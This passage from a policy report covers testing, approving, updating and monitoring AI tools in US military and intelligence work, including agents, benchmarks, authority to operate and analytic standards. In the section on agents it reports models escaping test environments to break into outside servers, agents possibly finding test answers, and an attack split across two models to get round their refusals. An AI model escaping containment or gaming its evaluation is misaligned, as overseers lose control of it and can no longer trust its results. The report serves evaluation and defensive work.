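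In the first phase, preparing for assurance, the team describes the need, the system, its users and its foreseeable misuse. It then defines the claims, decides what evidence would support each one and who will review it, and writes a plan for monitoring the system later. In the second phase, establishing assurance, the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, fixes any problems and checks the fixes. Early rounds look for hazards, and later ones test the system in realistic conditions. The phase ends when the reviewers accept the case for the top-level claim. In the third phase, maintaining assurance, the team monitors the system, handles incidents, and reassesses the system at intervals and after major changes.

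The framework sets no pass marks and does not assign responsibilities. It calls a system "assured" when the relevant people are confident enough in the claim and have accepted the case. Its value therefore depends on reviewers being willing to reject cases, because a persuasive but mistaken one would qualify if they accepted it.

The signals unit's case would look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
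|---|---|---|---|
| The tool gets more important messages into the pile than the linguists do | 200 known important messages among 200,000 others, then a trial with linguists | 146 found against a pass mark of 132; linguists recognised 85% of them, so the unit found 62 of every 100, up from 54 | The messages come from past operations |
| Fewer than one in 20 translations has a serious error | A linguist's check of 93 translations | One serious error, which is the most the pass mark allows | One person judged what counts as serious |

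The unit also has no good evidence about how the tool handles the dialect of a brigade that has just moved into the area. Only four of the 200 important messages are in that dialect. The tool found all four, but a tool that missed half of such messages would do the same one time in 16. The unit can still field the tool if linguists go on choosing the dialect messages themselves until they have collected enough for a proper test.

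### Why general-purpose models strain the method

Testers of ordinary software can rarely try every input, so they group inputs that the program should treat alike and try a few from each group. If a program accepts ages from 18 to 65, a tester tries 17, 18, 40, 65 and 66. This works because the tester knows where the boundaries are.

A language model accepts any text, and nobody can set the boundaries of its input in advance. It may rank two messages very differently because one has a spelling mistake, even if they look alike to a linguist. The Department of Defense's office for developmental testing acknowledges in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. The department's operational test manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative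 AI until procedures for it mature. The models on GenAI.mil are generative, so the department's main rules for operational tests of AI were not written for its most widely used AI. Testers may well have other instructions for such models, some of them secret.

A model may also answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the ranking tool catches 73% of 200 important messages on average. It might catch the same 146 every time, in which case a second run would recover none of the messages the first one missed. Or it might have a 73% chance of catching each message on each run, and then a second run would recover most of them. Testers can't distinguish these cases from one pass through the test set, so they should run each message several times and report how many the tool always catches, sometimes catches and never catches. They should not count five runs of 200 messages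 as 1,000 trials, though, because the test still covers only 200 messages.

Results also depend on wording and setting. The instructions the unit gives the model are part of the tool, and a small edit to them can change the score. Testers should settle the instructions before the test and try a few paraphrases to see how much the wording matters.

The same weakness affects grading. Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so testers increasingly use another model. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) review research in which such graders gave different verdicts when someone reworded the marking scheme without changing its meaning. They think model graders are better for exploring and sorting results than for certifying a system. A unit that uses one could have a linguist mark a random sample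 of the same answers and check how often the linguist and the model agree.

### When the system takes actions

The unit might next want its tool to act as an agent, searching other databases for related messages and alerting neighbouring units by itself. Testers then have to judge a chain of steps instead of one answer. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, a chain of 20 steps comes out right 36% of the time. Good agents correct some of their mistakes, so the real figure may be much better, but nobody can work it out from tests of single steps.

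Richard and colleagues studied this problem for command and control, the work of directing forces. They took 240 test practices from 26 official documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, all of which hold less well for AI agents. These include that testers can specify the inputs, that the system stays the same until someone changes it, and that a system built from good parts will behave predictably.

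In one scenario, an agent that reassigns units proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, one hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassignment" and try only one of them. In another scenario, three subordinate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions and timetables for the same forces, so the fault appears only when someone puts the plans together. If an agent has a memory, what it has stored can also change its behaviour when nobody has changed the software, so test results can go out of date without anyone noticing.

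The study's main conclusion is that a test can satisfy every procedure and still poorly predict how an agent will behave in the field. The weak point is the argument connecting the test results to the claims, both of which may be sound. Richard and colleagues think narrower claims can still hold if the methods behind them mature. Testers could approve an agent for one defined role, grade the steps it took as well as the result, measure how much its behaviour varies between runs, and put firm limits on its most dangerous actions.

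The last of these is probably the most useful to the signals unit. The unit can require a linguist's approval for every alert and enforce this with ordinary software between the model and the network. Testers can then check the rule with old methods, attempting thousands of unapproved alerts and confirming that none gets out. They will know that the agent cannot send a false alert by itself, even if they do not know how often it will try.

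A system can also be unsafe even when each model in it is safe on its own. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment with two models that each complied with less than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests. When the attacker split the work between them, the attacker got harmful results 43% of the time. The experiment did not use a military system, but it is a good reason to test attacks on the assembled system as well as on each model.

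The study has important limits, most of which its authors state. They inferred the strain on test methods from the characteristics of agents and did not test any agents. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed solutions that classified programmes have already found to some of these problems. They found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. They also did not cover how to test whether people can supervise an agent, which needs experiments on people. The study is a good guide to where tests of agents are likely to mislead, but it cannot show how often they do.

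Agents can also interfere with the test. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being evaluated for their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another American company. Anthropic then found three cases in its own records of models reaching outside systems during tests. An agent that escapes its test environment can do harm. It might also find the answers to the test, in which case a good score means nothing. Testers have to check that the environment is secure before they trust the results.

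### Vendors' benchmarks and the government's own tests

Much of this work is expensive, and vendors offer a cheaper alternative by publishing their models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. War on the Rocks criticizes the Pentagon for relying on these scores instead of owning its tests, an approach it calls "rent-a-bench."

A vendor's score can be accurate and still mislead. The vendor chooses which benchmark results to publish and may use settings that a military network cannot match. The model's training data may have included the questions, so that it recalls answers instead of working them out. Most importantly, the benchmark tasks differ from the agency's own. A high score in translating news articles is weak evidence that a model can translate text messages full of slang, abbreviations and false names. Benchmarks are still useful for drawing up a shortlist,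 because a model that does badly on easy public tests is unlikely to do well on intercepts.

The government is trying to build its own benchmarks. In March the Defense Innovation Unit issued two requests, the second for benchmarks that work at the unclassified, secret and top-secret levels and are hard to game, according to Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. Vendors must also supply methods for breaking a mission into tasks that testers can measure. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, announced a programme to grade models on exclusive data in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Vendors cannot train their models on these data if they stay private.

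NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them of unreleased models and often with safeguards reduced, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. These evaluations focus on capabilities and risks that bear on national security, such as what a model could do in the wrong hands, so officials should be careful about what they conclude from them. A model can do well in such an evaluation and still be useless for ranking intercepts.

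Government-owned tests mislead in other ways. Testers base them on past operations, so they favour models suited to past conflicts. Outsiders cannot criticise a secret test, so a mistake in its answer key can remain for years. If the linguists who wrote the key misread a code word, a model that reads it correctly will lose marks. Officials who have paid for a test may also keep using it after it has become too easy, when every model scores about 98% and the differences between them are mostly luck.

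### What a hallucination rate tells a unit

Non-specialists are more likely to see published rates of hallucination, or invented facts, than any other benchmark result. On the HalluLens benchmark, rates for short factual questions varied widely, and War on the Rocks reports that models also invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. These results suggest that nobody should use an unaided model as a reference book, at least not one from that generation.

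The signals unit can conclude much less. Short factual questions test what a model remembers, but a translation tool has the text in front of it and is likely to invent less. It will also make different kinds of mistakes, such as dropping a "not".

The way testers calculate the error rate also matters. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while another declines 60 of them, answers 40 and gets 20 wrong. The second model has a lower error rate as a share of questions asked (20% against 30%) but a higher one as a share of answers given (50% against 30%). An analyst who can look up whatever the model declines to answer may prefer the second model because it makes fewer false statements, but it also gives only 20 right answers against the first model's 70.

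A low rate of false sentences can also put errors in many reports. If 2% of a model's sentences are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of its 25-sentence reports will contain at least one false sentence.

A unit that wants a current error rate has to measure it on the model version it will use, with its own documents and instructions. This need not take long. If linguists check 100 answers and find five wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but it applies to the unit's own work and is narrow enough to rule out the tool for a task that requires 99% accuracy.

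### Does testing hold up useful tools?

These steps take time, and a tool that spends months in testing helps nobody in the meantime. A model may even be out of date by the time a long test ends. The Cipher Brief's essay, which argues for more assurance, also warns against delaying AI "into irrelevance".

Part of the delay comes from repeated testing. Courtney, a US Navy officer, describes software that the Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, its testers would start over and would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Each service decides how large a sample must be and which statistical methods are acceptable. The services also often label their data differently, so one cannot easily run another's tests.

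He proposes three levels of joint certification. Office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Analysis and logistics tools would get a 15-day review that starts from the other service's evidence. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through the full process. This would remove much repetition, but the middle level would include the intercept filter, whose worst errors are invisible, and 15 days is a short time to discover that the other service's evidence does not fit.

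Reusing tests saves more time. Suppose the signals unit needs ten weeks to find its 200 important messages and agree on the answers, and one week to run a tool through them. If five units each build a test for their own tool, they spend 55 weeks in total. If they can share one test set, they spend 15, and each later tool takes one more week. A short test is also much easier to justify to an impatient commander.

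The saving shrinks as repeated use makes the test set less reliable. Each time a vendor learns its score, adjusts its tool and tries again, the tool fits those messages a little better but does not necessarily improve on others. The unit can slow this by telling vendors only whether they passed, keeping some messages in reserve and replacing a share of the test set every year.

Testing an agent takes more than a set of files. It requires a copy of the networks the agent will work on, people to attack it and operators to use it, all in an isolated environment it cannot escape. The argument for a shared range is that few units could build this themselves. The range planned in the White House memorandum of June could meet this need, and Nguyen and Horowitz list a dedicated range among the things the government needs for its standards to be meaningful. But War on the Rocks calls such directives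 aspirational until Congress funds them.

Ondrejka makes the case for such ranges as chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company has a commercial interest in them. He argues that a good range will find faults in his own products as readily as in a competitor's, and that a commander is better off with a tool that has already failed in testing than with one that fails in a crisis.

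A test range could itself become a bottleneck. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Even with enough staff, a range that ran 40 tests a year would need more than nine years to test each use once. Most of those uses do not need a range and could be tested with a shared test set on an office computer. To save more time, CNAS suggests that officials adapt safety rules for test events to uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk than those of crewed ones.

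Neither side has much measured evidence. Courtney gives no estimate of what his scheme would cost or how many months it would save. War on the Rocks offers no figures for its argument that thin testing eventually slows adoption because operators bypass tools they distrust. The best public example of combining speed with testing is still the 18th Airborne Corps, whose exercises doubled as tests of each new version of Maven. The Pentagon could get better evidence by recording when testing of each new system started and ended, and when the computers, the data and the authority to operate were ready. After a year it would know how many tools had waited for a test and how many would have been delayed anyway.

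## Approving frequent model updates and monitoring systems in use

A tool that has passed its tests still needs an authority to operate, and officials designed that approval for software that seldom changes. Each time a vendor replaces a frontier model, the unit using it has to check that the new version is safe to connect and still does the job.

### How an authority to operate works

American law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information systems. Agency heads delegate this, through their chief information officers, to authorising officials, who each accept the security risk for certain kinds of system. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, follows an imaginary drone program through the process, known as the Risk Management Framework (RMF):

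1. The team finds an authorising official with the right remit and learns what that official expects.
2. It rates the sensitivity of the information the system will handle.
3. It selects security controls, such as encryption or rules on who may log in, from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred.
4. It puts the controls in place and uploads evidence of them.
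5. An assessor reviews the evidence, interviews staff and inspects the system.
6. The official accepts the remaining risk or sends the file back.
7. The team monitors the controls for as long as the system runs.

The approval covers the people, procedures and mission as well as the software, so a second unit that wants to use the same program for a different job needs its own approval.

Carroll searched public and internal government records and found no figures for how long authorisation usually takes, either in total or for any stage. War on the Rocks says that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said it can take up to two years, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its own projects found timelines of up to 36 months. These are probably the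 slow cases. The starting point also varies, with program managers counting from the award of the contract and officials from the day they receive a complete file.

Much of the delay seems to come before any security work starts. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and no directory shows who covers what. At least one program found an official whose backlog was more than a year long. Waiting for passwords to the website that lists the official's requirements then delayed more than half of the 20 projects. An official with a handful of staff may be responsible for hundreds of systems, and may return a file because a document is missing. Officials also have little reason to hurry, since a breach would count against them and a delay would not. Carroll drew this account from practitioners and calls her breakdown of the time illustrative.

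The signals unit's intercept filter would probably need approval under two sets of rules. Raw intelligence usually falls under the Director of National Intelligence's rules, and an ordinary military approval does not satisfy them, though a few officials can grant both approvals. Carroll thinks the intelligence agencies can be faster because they have flatter organisations and a single process. Their approval times are no more public than the Pentagon's.

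### When models change faster than approvals

If approval takes 15 months and the vendor replaces its model every three months, the model is five versions behind by the time it is approved. To meet Hegseth's 30-day rule, approval would have to be at least 12 times faster.

A team can save much of this time by building on a platform that the government has already secured. Carroll reports that a program designed for such a platform can inherit more than 80% of its controls. Even then, 30 days is short. In mid-June OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in July (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), but the Pentagon did not announce its arrival, together with Grok, until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Adding a vendor is harder than updating a model already on the platform, so this delay is weak evidence about how often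 the Pentagon meets the rule.

Teams must also report "significant" changes to an approved system, and these may need a new review, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A team with an urgent fix can release it and risk a reprimand, or hold it for months while troops use the faulty version. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of software whose fixes were waiting for approval. That is one person's judgement of an unnamed case, but an old version can clearly be more dangerous than an updated one.

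For AI, the vague wording can also let through changes that need more checking. A new model on the same server, with the same access rules, might count as a minor change for security yet translate a dialect much worse. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* warns that program offices may treat such changes as ordinary software updates and skip the performance checks. A unit can avoid this by requiring two signatures for every new version, one for security and one for performance.

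### Faster approval

Under a continuous authority to operate, an official approves a team's pipeline (its tools and procedures for writing, scanning and releasing code). The team can then release updates without seeking approval for each one. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018, and the Pentagon set criteria for the whole department in 2024. This approach makes updates much faster but doesn't speed up the first approval. Carroll found that claims of approval "in a day" nearly always come from teams that had already built the pipeline.

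The method is also weaker for AI than for ordinary software. Scanners look for known flaws in code, but a model is mostly a file of numbers. A new version could pass every scan even if it had become worse at handling a dialect or easier to trick with injected instructions. The pipeline therefore needs a performance test that can stop a release.

Reciprocity means that one service accepts another's approval. Hegseth called for this in the Department of War memorandum, and Congress has legislated for it more than once, but War on the Rocks calls it "largely aspirational". According to Carroll, this is because officials want different controls and paperwork, often cannot see that a reusable file exists, and gain nothing by accepting a colleague's judgement. She proposes that a valid approval from any military or intelligence official should count everywhere, except for listed high-risk systems,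 and that automated attacks should test each system continuously. That would remove much duplicated security work, but it would not show that a filter tested on one region's messages works on another's.

The Pentagon is also using AI for paperwork, and Stanley's office is piloting agents that write compliance documents. On 23 October 2026 the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which automatically checks vendors' code in near real time, even before they have a contract. The Army plans to add frontier AI models to it (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Officials still make the final decision on risk, and vendors must still find a unit that wants their product, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. Early feedback should help, because many vendors now learn what the Army expects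 only after they sign a contract. Automated paperwork is riskier because, as Carroll found, officials who cannot judge the technology often judge the file instead, so one that "looks right" passes more easily. If software can make every file look right, a file's appearance will no longer be even a rough guide to the system's quality.

Congress has tried to change officials' incentives through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which requires time limits, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal them. These provisions do not bind the intelligence agencies. Deadlines also don't add staff, so overloaded officials may meet them by reading less. A Pentagon framework announced in September 2025 is meant to replace periodic checklists with automated monitoring. The department's chief information officer said this year that further reforms were building on it, according to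 GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. Carroll expects the framework to help cloud software more than AI on drones, and thinks it is too early to measure its effect.

### Checking a new version

Retesting only what changed works well for ordinary software. If programmers alter the screen that displays a map, testers check that screen and whatever connects to it. Retraining a language model can change its answer to any question, so testers cannot treat any part of the model as unaffected. They can keep their results for everything around the model, such as the rule that blocks alerts without a linguist's approval. They have to rerun the model's own tests, but they need not regrade every answer.

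A team can also run the new model silently beside the old one. Both receive the same live messages, but linguists see only the old model's output while the team compares the two. This tests the new model on current slang, and its mistakes cannot mislead anyone. However, running both models takes twice the computing power, and the team cannot learn how linguists will react to the new output. The method also works poorly for agents, because once the silent agent would have acted differently from the live one, everything it sees afterwards results from the live agent's choice.

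Releasing a new version to a few units first shows how people use it and limits the harm it can do. But if the version fails once in 1,000 cases and the trial covers 500, there is a 60% chance that no failure will occur. Units that volunteer are also likely to be keener and better trained than those that receive the version later.

The team has to be able to return to the old model if the new version performs poorly. This means keeping the old model with its instructions and settings, and rehearsing the switch before release, because an untested procedure may fail when it is needed. The vendor may stop running the old version, so the contract should guarantee access to it for a fixed period. Switching back may also restore the security flaw that prompted the update. It does not erase what the new version has written into databases, but if every entry is labelled with the version that wrote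 it, the team can find and check the affected entries.

### A 30-day calendar

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to copy coordinates from field reports onto a digital map, and its commander will accept at most one wrong entry in 1,000. The vendor releases a new version, and the headquarters has 30 days, or about 20 working days, to adopt it. Its graders can check 100 entries a day against the original reports.

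If the graders worked all 20 days and found no errors in 2,000 cases, the team could claim an error rate below about 0.15%. The commander's limit is 0.1%, which would take 2,995 cases without an error, or 30 working days, to support. The graders will also have fewer than 20 days, because the team has to install the version first and decide on it before the 20 days end.

| Working days | Work | Cases graded so far | Error rate supported if none is wrong |
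|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Install the version on a test network, record its settings, run security checks and attacks | 0 | None |
| 4–13 | Run it silently beside the old version and grade its entries | 1,000 | Below 0.3% |
| 14–15 | Decide on release and rehearse the switch back | 1,000 | Below 0.3% |
| 16–20 | Release it to one brigade that sends 100 reports a day, and grade every entry | 1,500 | Below 0.2% |

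Even a good version may make a mistake during the trial, and the graders would then need about 4,700 cases to support the 0.1% claim.

Grading capacity is proportional to the number of graders, so the headquarters would need three times as many graders to grade 3,000 cases in the ten days before release.

Reused cases don't need graders, because a computer can compare the new version's coordinates with answers people have already checked. If the headquarters has 2,000 such cases, it can rerun them in an afternoon and add the 1,000 it grades by hand, for a total of 3,000. But rerunning old cases doesn't test how the new version handles a report format that units adopted last month.

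The headquarters can do better still by comparing the two versions. In ten days of silent running, both process the same 10,000 reports, and a computer finds, say, 200 in which their coordinates differ. Where they agree, the new version can be wrong only if the old one is wrong too, so the graders need to check only the 200, which takes two days. If they find no case in which the new version is wrong and the old one right, the rate of new errors is below 0.03%. If earlier grading put the old version's error rate below 0.07%, the new version's is below 0.1%, with slightly less confidence than in a single large test. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. It also works less well for translations, because two translations can be worded differently and both be right.

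A narrower release reduces the number of errors but not the error rate. At a rate of 0.3%, the whole headquarters could have three wrong entries a day across its 1,000 reports. One brigade would have about one every three days, and the graders could catch most of those because they check everything the brigade sends. The brigade would also add 100 cases a day, bringing the total to 3,000 after three more weeks. The headquarters could then extend the new version to everyone, about seven weeks after its release.

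A headquarters can reasonably skip a model version that offers it no benefit. If it used two vendors' models, each with a new version every three months, and adopted every version, it would spend about 160 working days a year following these calendars. A fair reading of Hegseth's rule allows skipping, since the rule does not order every unit to switch within the 30 days.

### Gaps in the guidance and the contracts

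The study of acquisition guidance compared its imaginary targeting program with an ordinary flight planner under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. It rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, the guidance was explicit only on testing. It was partial on data rights, cybersecurity and traceability, management after release, and human oversight. The same documents were generally sufficient for the flight planner, which suggests that the gaps are specific to AI.

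The pathway's guidance provides for monitoring and updates after release, but it sets no standard for detecting drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions move away from those it learned from. It does not specify when a program must retrain a model or seek a new approval, and it does not require a record linking each release to its data, model and software. Without that record, a team whose tool picked a wrong target might be unable to tell whether the software had been hacked or the data poisoned, or to be sure which earlier version was sound.

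The Pentagon has since filled part of this gap. Its September instruction on software requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk. The requirement may not cover every model inside a finished weapon or intelligence tool. The study is limited because one author did all the ratings, the guidance dates from November 2025 and the programs are hypothetical. It can show where guidance is missing, but program offices may well have written their own triggers.

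For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), auditors reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), and interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five agencies had trouble working out how to test AI before and after buying it. GSA has one good answer, which is to run the models on USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies, through the same set of tests over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their higher prices.

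An agency's ability to update models often and monitor them in use depends on its contracts. Maven's officials told the auditors that their early contracts lacked clear requirements, so they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a planning tool through an existing contract to save time, but could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

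The auditors also found that agencies did not record what they had learned. Officials at Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking because it added too little for its cost, but did not write down why. The department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention that could have used the lesson. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing disaster damage confused different types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record for colleagues who might use the same contract. None of the four agencies' policies required such records. GAO recommended that all four collect lessons and send them to a shared repository, and all agreed.

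GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common such lapses are. Secret programs may also keep their lessons elsewhere. A unit can preserve its lessons by turning every error it finds into a test case for the next version. If FEMA's staff had saved 50 pictures of homes the model got wrong, they could have tested each update on them in minutes.

### What to watch after release

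A tool can begin to fail even if no one has updated it, because the messages, the enemy or the users have changed. Before release, the team should therefore agree what it will monitor and what findings would lead it to withdraw the tool.

| What to watch | How | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Rerun a fixed set of old cases each week and grade a fresh random sample | The fresh sample shows an error rate above the approved limit: return to the old version or to manual work |
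| Users' corrections | Count how often users change the output, as a share of what they check | A rise too large to be chance: grade a bigger sample at once, and withdraw the tool if it confirms the rise |
| Near misses | Log every error that somebody caught just before it did harm | One that could have killed people: stop that use until the team knows the cause |
| Poisoned data | Record the source and date of each item, and compare answers with and without a doubtful source | Signs of tampering: cut off the source and go back to the last clean copy of the data |

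The two checks for drift catch different faults. If the score on old cases falls, somebody has changed the model, its settings or the computers it runs on. If that score holds but the score on the fresh sample falls, the unit's messages have changed, and going back to the previous version may not help.

Linguists' corrections are the easiest monitoring data to collect. Suppose linguists check 500 of the tool's translations a week and normally correct ten (2%). A week with 20 or more corrections would happen by chance about once in six years, so 20 is a sensible threshold for investigating. If the error rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all weeks, and the team would probably notice within a fortnight. A fall in corrections is harder to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the linguists may have stopped looking. The team can use the random sample to find out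 which has happened.

A near miss can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo did, but only if people report it. Mick Ryan's *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era* describes a 2022 study of the Russian army, which found that commanders who seemed to have failed usually lost their posts or were punished, so people hid failures. If a unit blames the analyst for every near miss, people will soon stop reporting them.

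Changing the model does not remove poisoned data, so they need a separate remedy. If an enemy has planted false reports in a database, an older version of the model will read the same reports and may well reach the same wrong answer. Ryan, a retired Australian general, thinks the worst case would be an enemy corrupting such systems without their owners knowing. An enemy may well do this slowly to avoid setting off alarms that detect sudden change, which is a good reason to keep dated copies of the data for months rather than days.

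Monitoring works only if somebody reads the results. Federal rules have required continuous security monitoring since 2014, but Carroll found that agencies rarely achieve it, partly because the work falls to the same few staff who handle approvals. A small unit should choose two or three signals it will actually check and name a person on each shift who can switch the tool off without asking permission.

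### Ukraine's update cycle

Ukrainian forces improve their drones much faster than the Pentagon approves software. Ryan cites a study by Oleksandra Molloy that puts the innovation cycle at one week to about three months. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) contrast this pace with Europe's practice of buying equipment over 10 to 20 years.

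Fast feedback works for drones because failures are easy to see. An operator usually knows from the video within minutes whether a drone reached its target, and can tell the developer the same day. Ukrainian units also upload video of their strikes, which officials verify before awarding points that the units can spend on new drones. This gives units a reason to report and gives officials evidence that does not depend on a developer's claims. But units earn nothing for uploading failures, so officials cannot tell from the verified videos how often a new version fails.

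A bad update often means losing only a cheap drone with nobody on board, which makes testing in battle more acceptable. Going back to the previous version of a drone's software may also be no safer than fielding a new one, because Russian operators have had time to learn to jam the old version.

Stanley describes a similar method for the Pentagon, in which it gets a tool to "80%", finds out what is broken and fixes it. Ryan's advice suggests a limit to this approach. He wants commanders to accept more failure at the tactical level but to list "intolerable failures" in advance, such as the needless death of civilians. He also warns against assuming that every early lesson from the front applies generally, since a fix that defeats one jammer may be useless against the next. An army could update an unarmed scout drone's navigation software at Ukraine's pace and still require the full approval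 schedule for the same drone's target-recognition software.

That division works only if engineers can update one part without affecting the other. Sofia and colleagues propose building systems this way and updating the safety evidence with each change. They admit that the methods, which come from industries such as car-making, have not yet been shown to work against an enemy. Their timetable places a demonstration of incremental certification between 2027 and 2029. In the meantime, engineers who change the navigation software will have to rerun the target-recognition tests as well.

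## Checking AI-assisted intelligence analysis

Monitoring can show how often a tool goes wrong, but an analyst also has to decide whether to believe the draft on the screen today. American analysts had rules for judging a draft long before they had language models. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required in 2004 that somebody evaluate intelligence products for sound method, as a research note from the National Intelligence University recounts. The standards for doing so are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies.)

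The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and sound in its tradecraft (working methods). Four of the nine tradecraft standards matter most for AI: describing sources, stating uncertainty, separating information from judgement, and considering alternatives. Because timeliness is also required, a warning that arrives too late has failed, even if it was thoroughly checked. Analysts may adapt the standards to the purpose and the deadline, so a two-line alert does not need everything a long estimate does.

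Each agency must grade a selection of its products against these standards and report to ODNI every year. ODNI passes findings to Congress, but the directive does not require publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether grades have risen or fallen since analysts began using AI.

### What the agencies are adopting

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The headline of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no humans wrote it. Neither account gives the report's subject or sources, or makes clear whether anyone checked it before it went out, so the report is weak evidence of what AI can do unaided.

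Ellis also announced AI "coworkers", which the CIA plans to build into all its analytic platforms within two years. They will draft key judgements, edit for clarity and check drafts against the tradecraft standards. He said they "won't do the thinking" for analysts, but a key judgement is the conclusion at the top of a report, and drafting one is hard to separate from thinking. He said in MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* that officers already had advanced models by September.

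CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* that buying and securing a new tool had often taken three years or more, and that the agency now aims to complete most purchases within six months. He promised to take "smart risks" and make corrections along the way, and added that only people can decide which path to follow.

In August, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency was partway through a 90-day sprint to build its first agency-wide AI platform, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). It is updating its chatbot, ChatDIA, so that AI agents can connect to other systems. Robert Kinney, its chief AI officer, wants to try agents on older data before giving them live missions, which is sensible. He also said that how agents will interact is a question of "tradecraft" that needs more work, so the agency may well finish the platform before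 it settles the rules for using it.

### The four standards in turn

The report on the Chinese ship's cargo looked like proper work. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* argues that a report's appearance used to be better evidence of its quality, because the person who wrote a judgement had also graded the sources and could answer questions about them. Software, it argues, may leave no record of which source supports which sentence. How far this is true depends on the standard. Suppose an analyst is using a language model to assess whether a foreign brigade near a border is preparing to attack.

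**Sourcing.** The analyst has to identify the sources behind each judgement and describe what affects their credibility, including their access, their motives, possible deception, and whether old information still holds. The database entry for the school in Minab would have failed that last check. A model can do much of the clerical work, such as attaching a reference to every sentence and listing reports more than a month old. But it can also write "a source with good access" when no document supports the phrase, or cite a real report that does not contain the claim.

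A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, makes the first kind of invention fairly easy to catch. Analysts must take the description of an intelligence source from the original document and explain any substantial change, so simple software can compare the description in a draft with the original. Analysts may write their own descriptions of public sources, so there may be nothing to compare them with, and an invented description is most likely to go unnoticed. In a draft that mixes public and secret sources, the public ones therefore deserve the most care.

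**Uncertainty.** The directive defines "unlikely" as a probability of 20–45%, "likely" as 55–80%, and "very likely" as 80–95%. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst may not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, as in "We assess with high confidence that an attack is likely." Software can flag such sentences in every draft.

It is hard to tell from a single generated draft whether "likely" reflects an estimate or only a habit of phrasing, but an agency can find out by checking many drafts against what happened. Of 100 judgements marked "likely", between 55 and 80 should come true. The agency could keep separate scores for judgements drafted by a model and those written by people, to see how reliable each group is.

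**Information and judgement.** If an informant reports that the brigade has left its barracks, a model's summary might read "the brigade has left its barracks", and a summary of that summary might begin "since the brigade's departure". Each version is shorter and presents the claim more as a fact. A model is good at sorting explicit sentences into information, assumption and judgement, and analysts should use it for this. It is less dependable at identifying assumptions that nobody wrote down, for example that the brigade would need its fuel trucks to attack. The report on the Chinese ship seems to have failed the standard of separating information from judgement more than any other.

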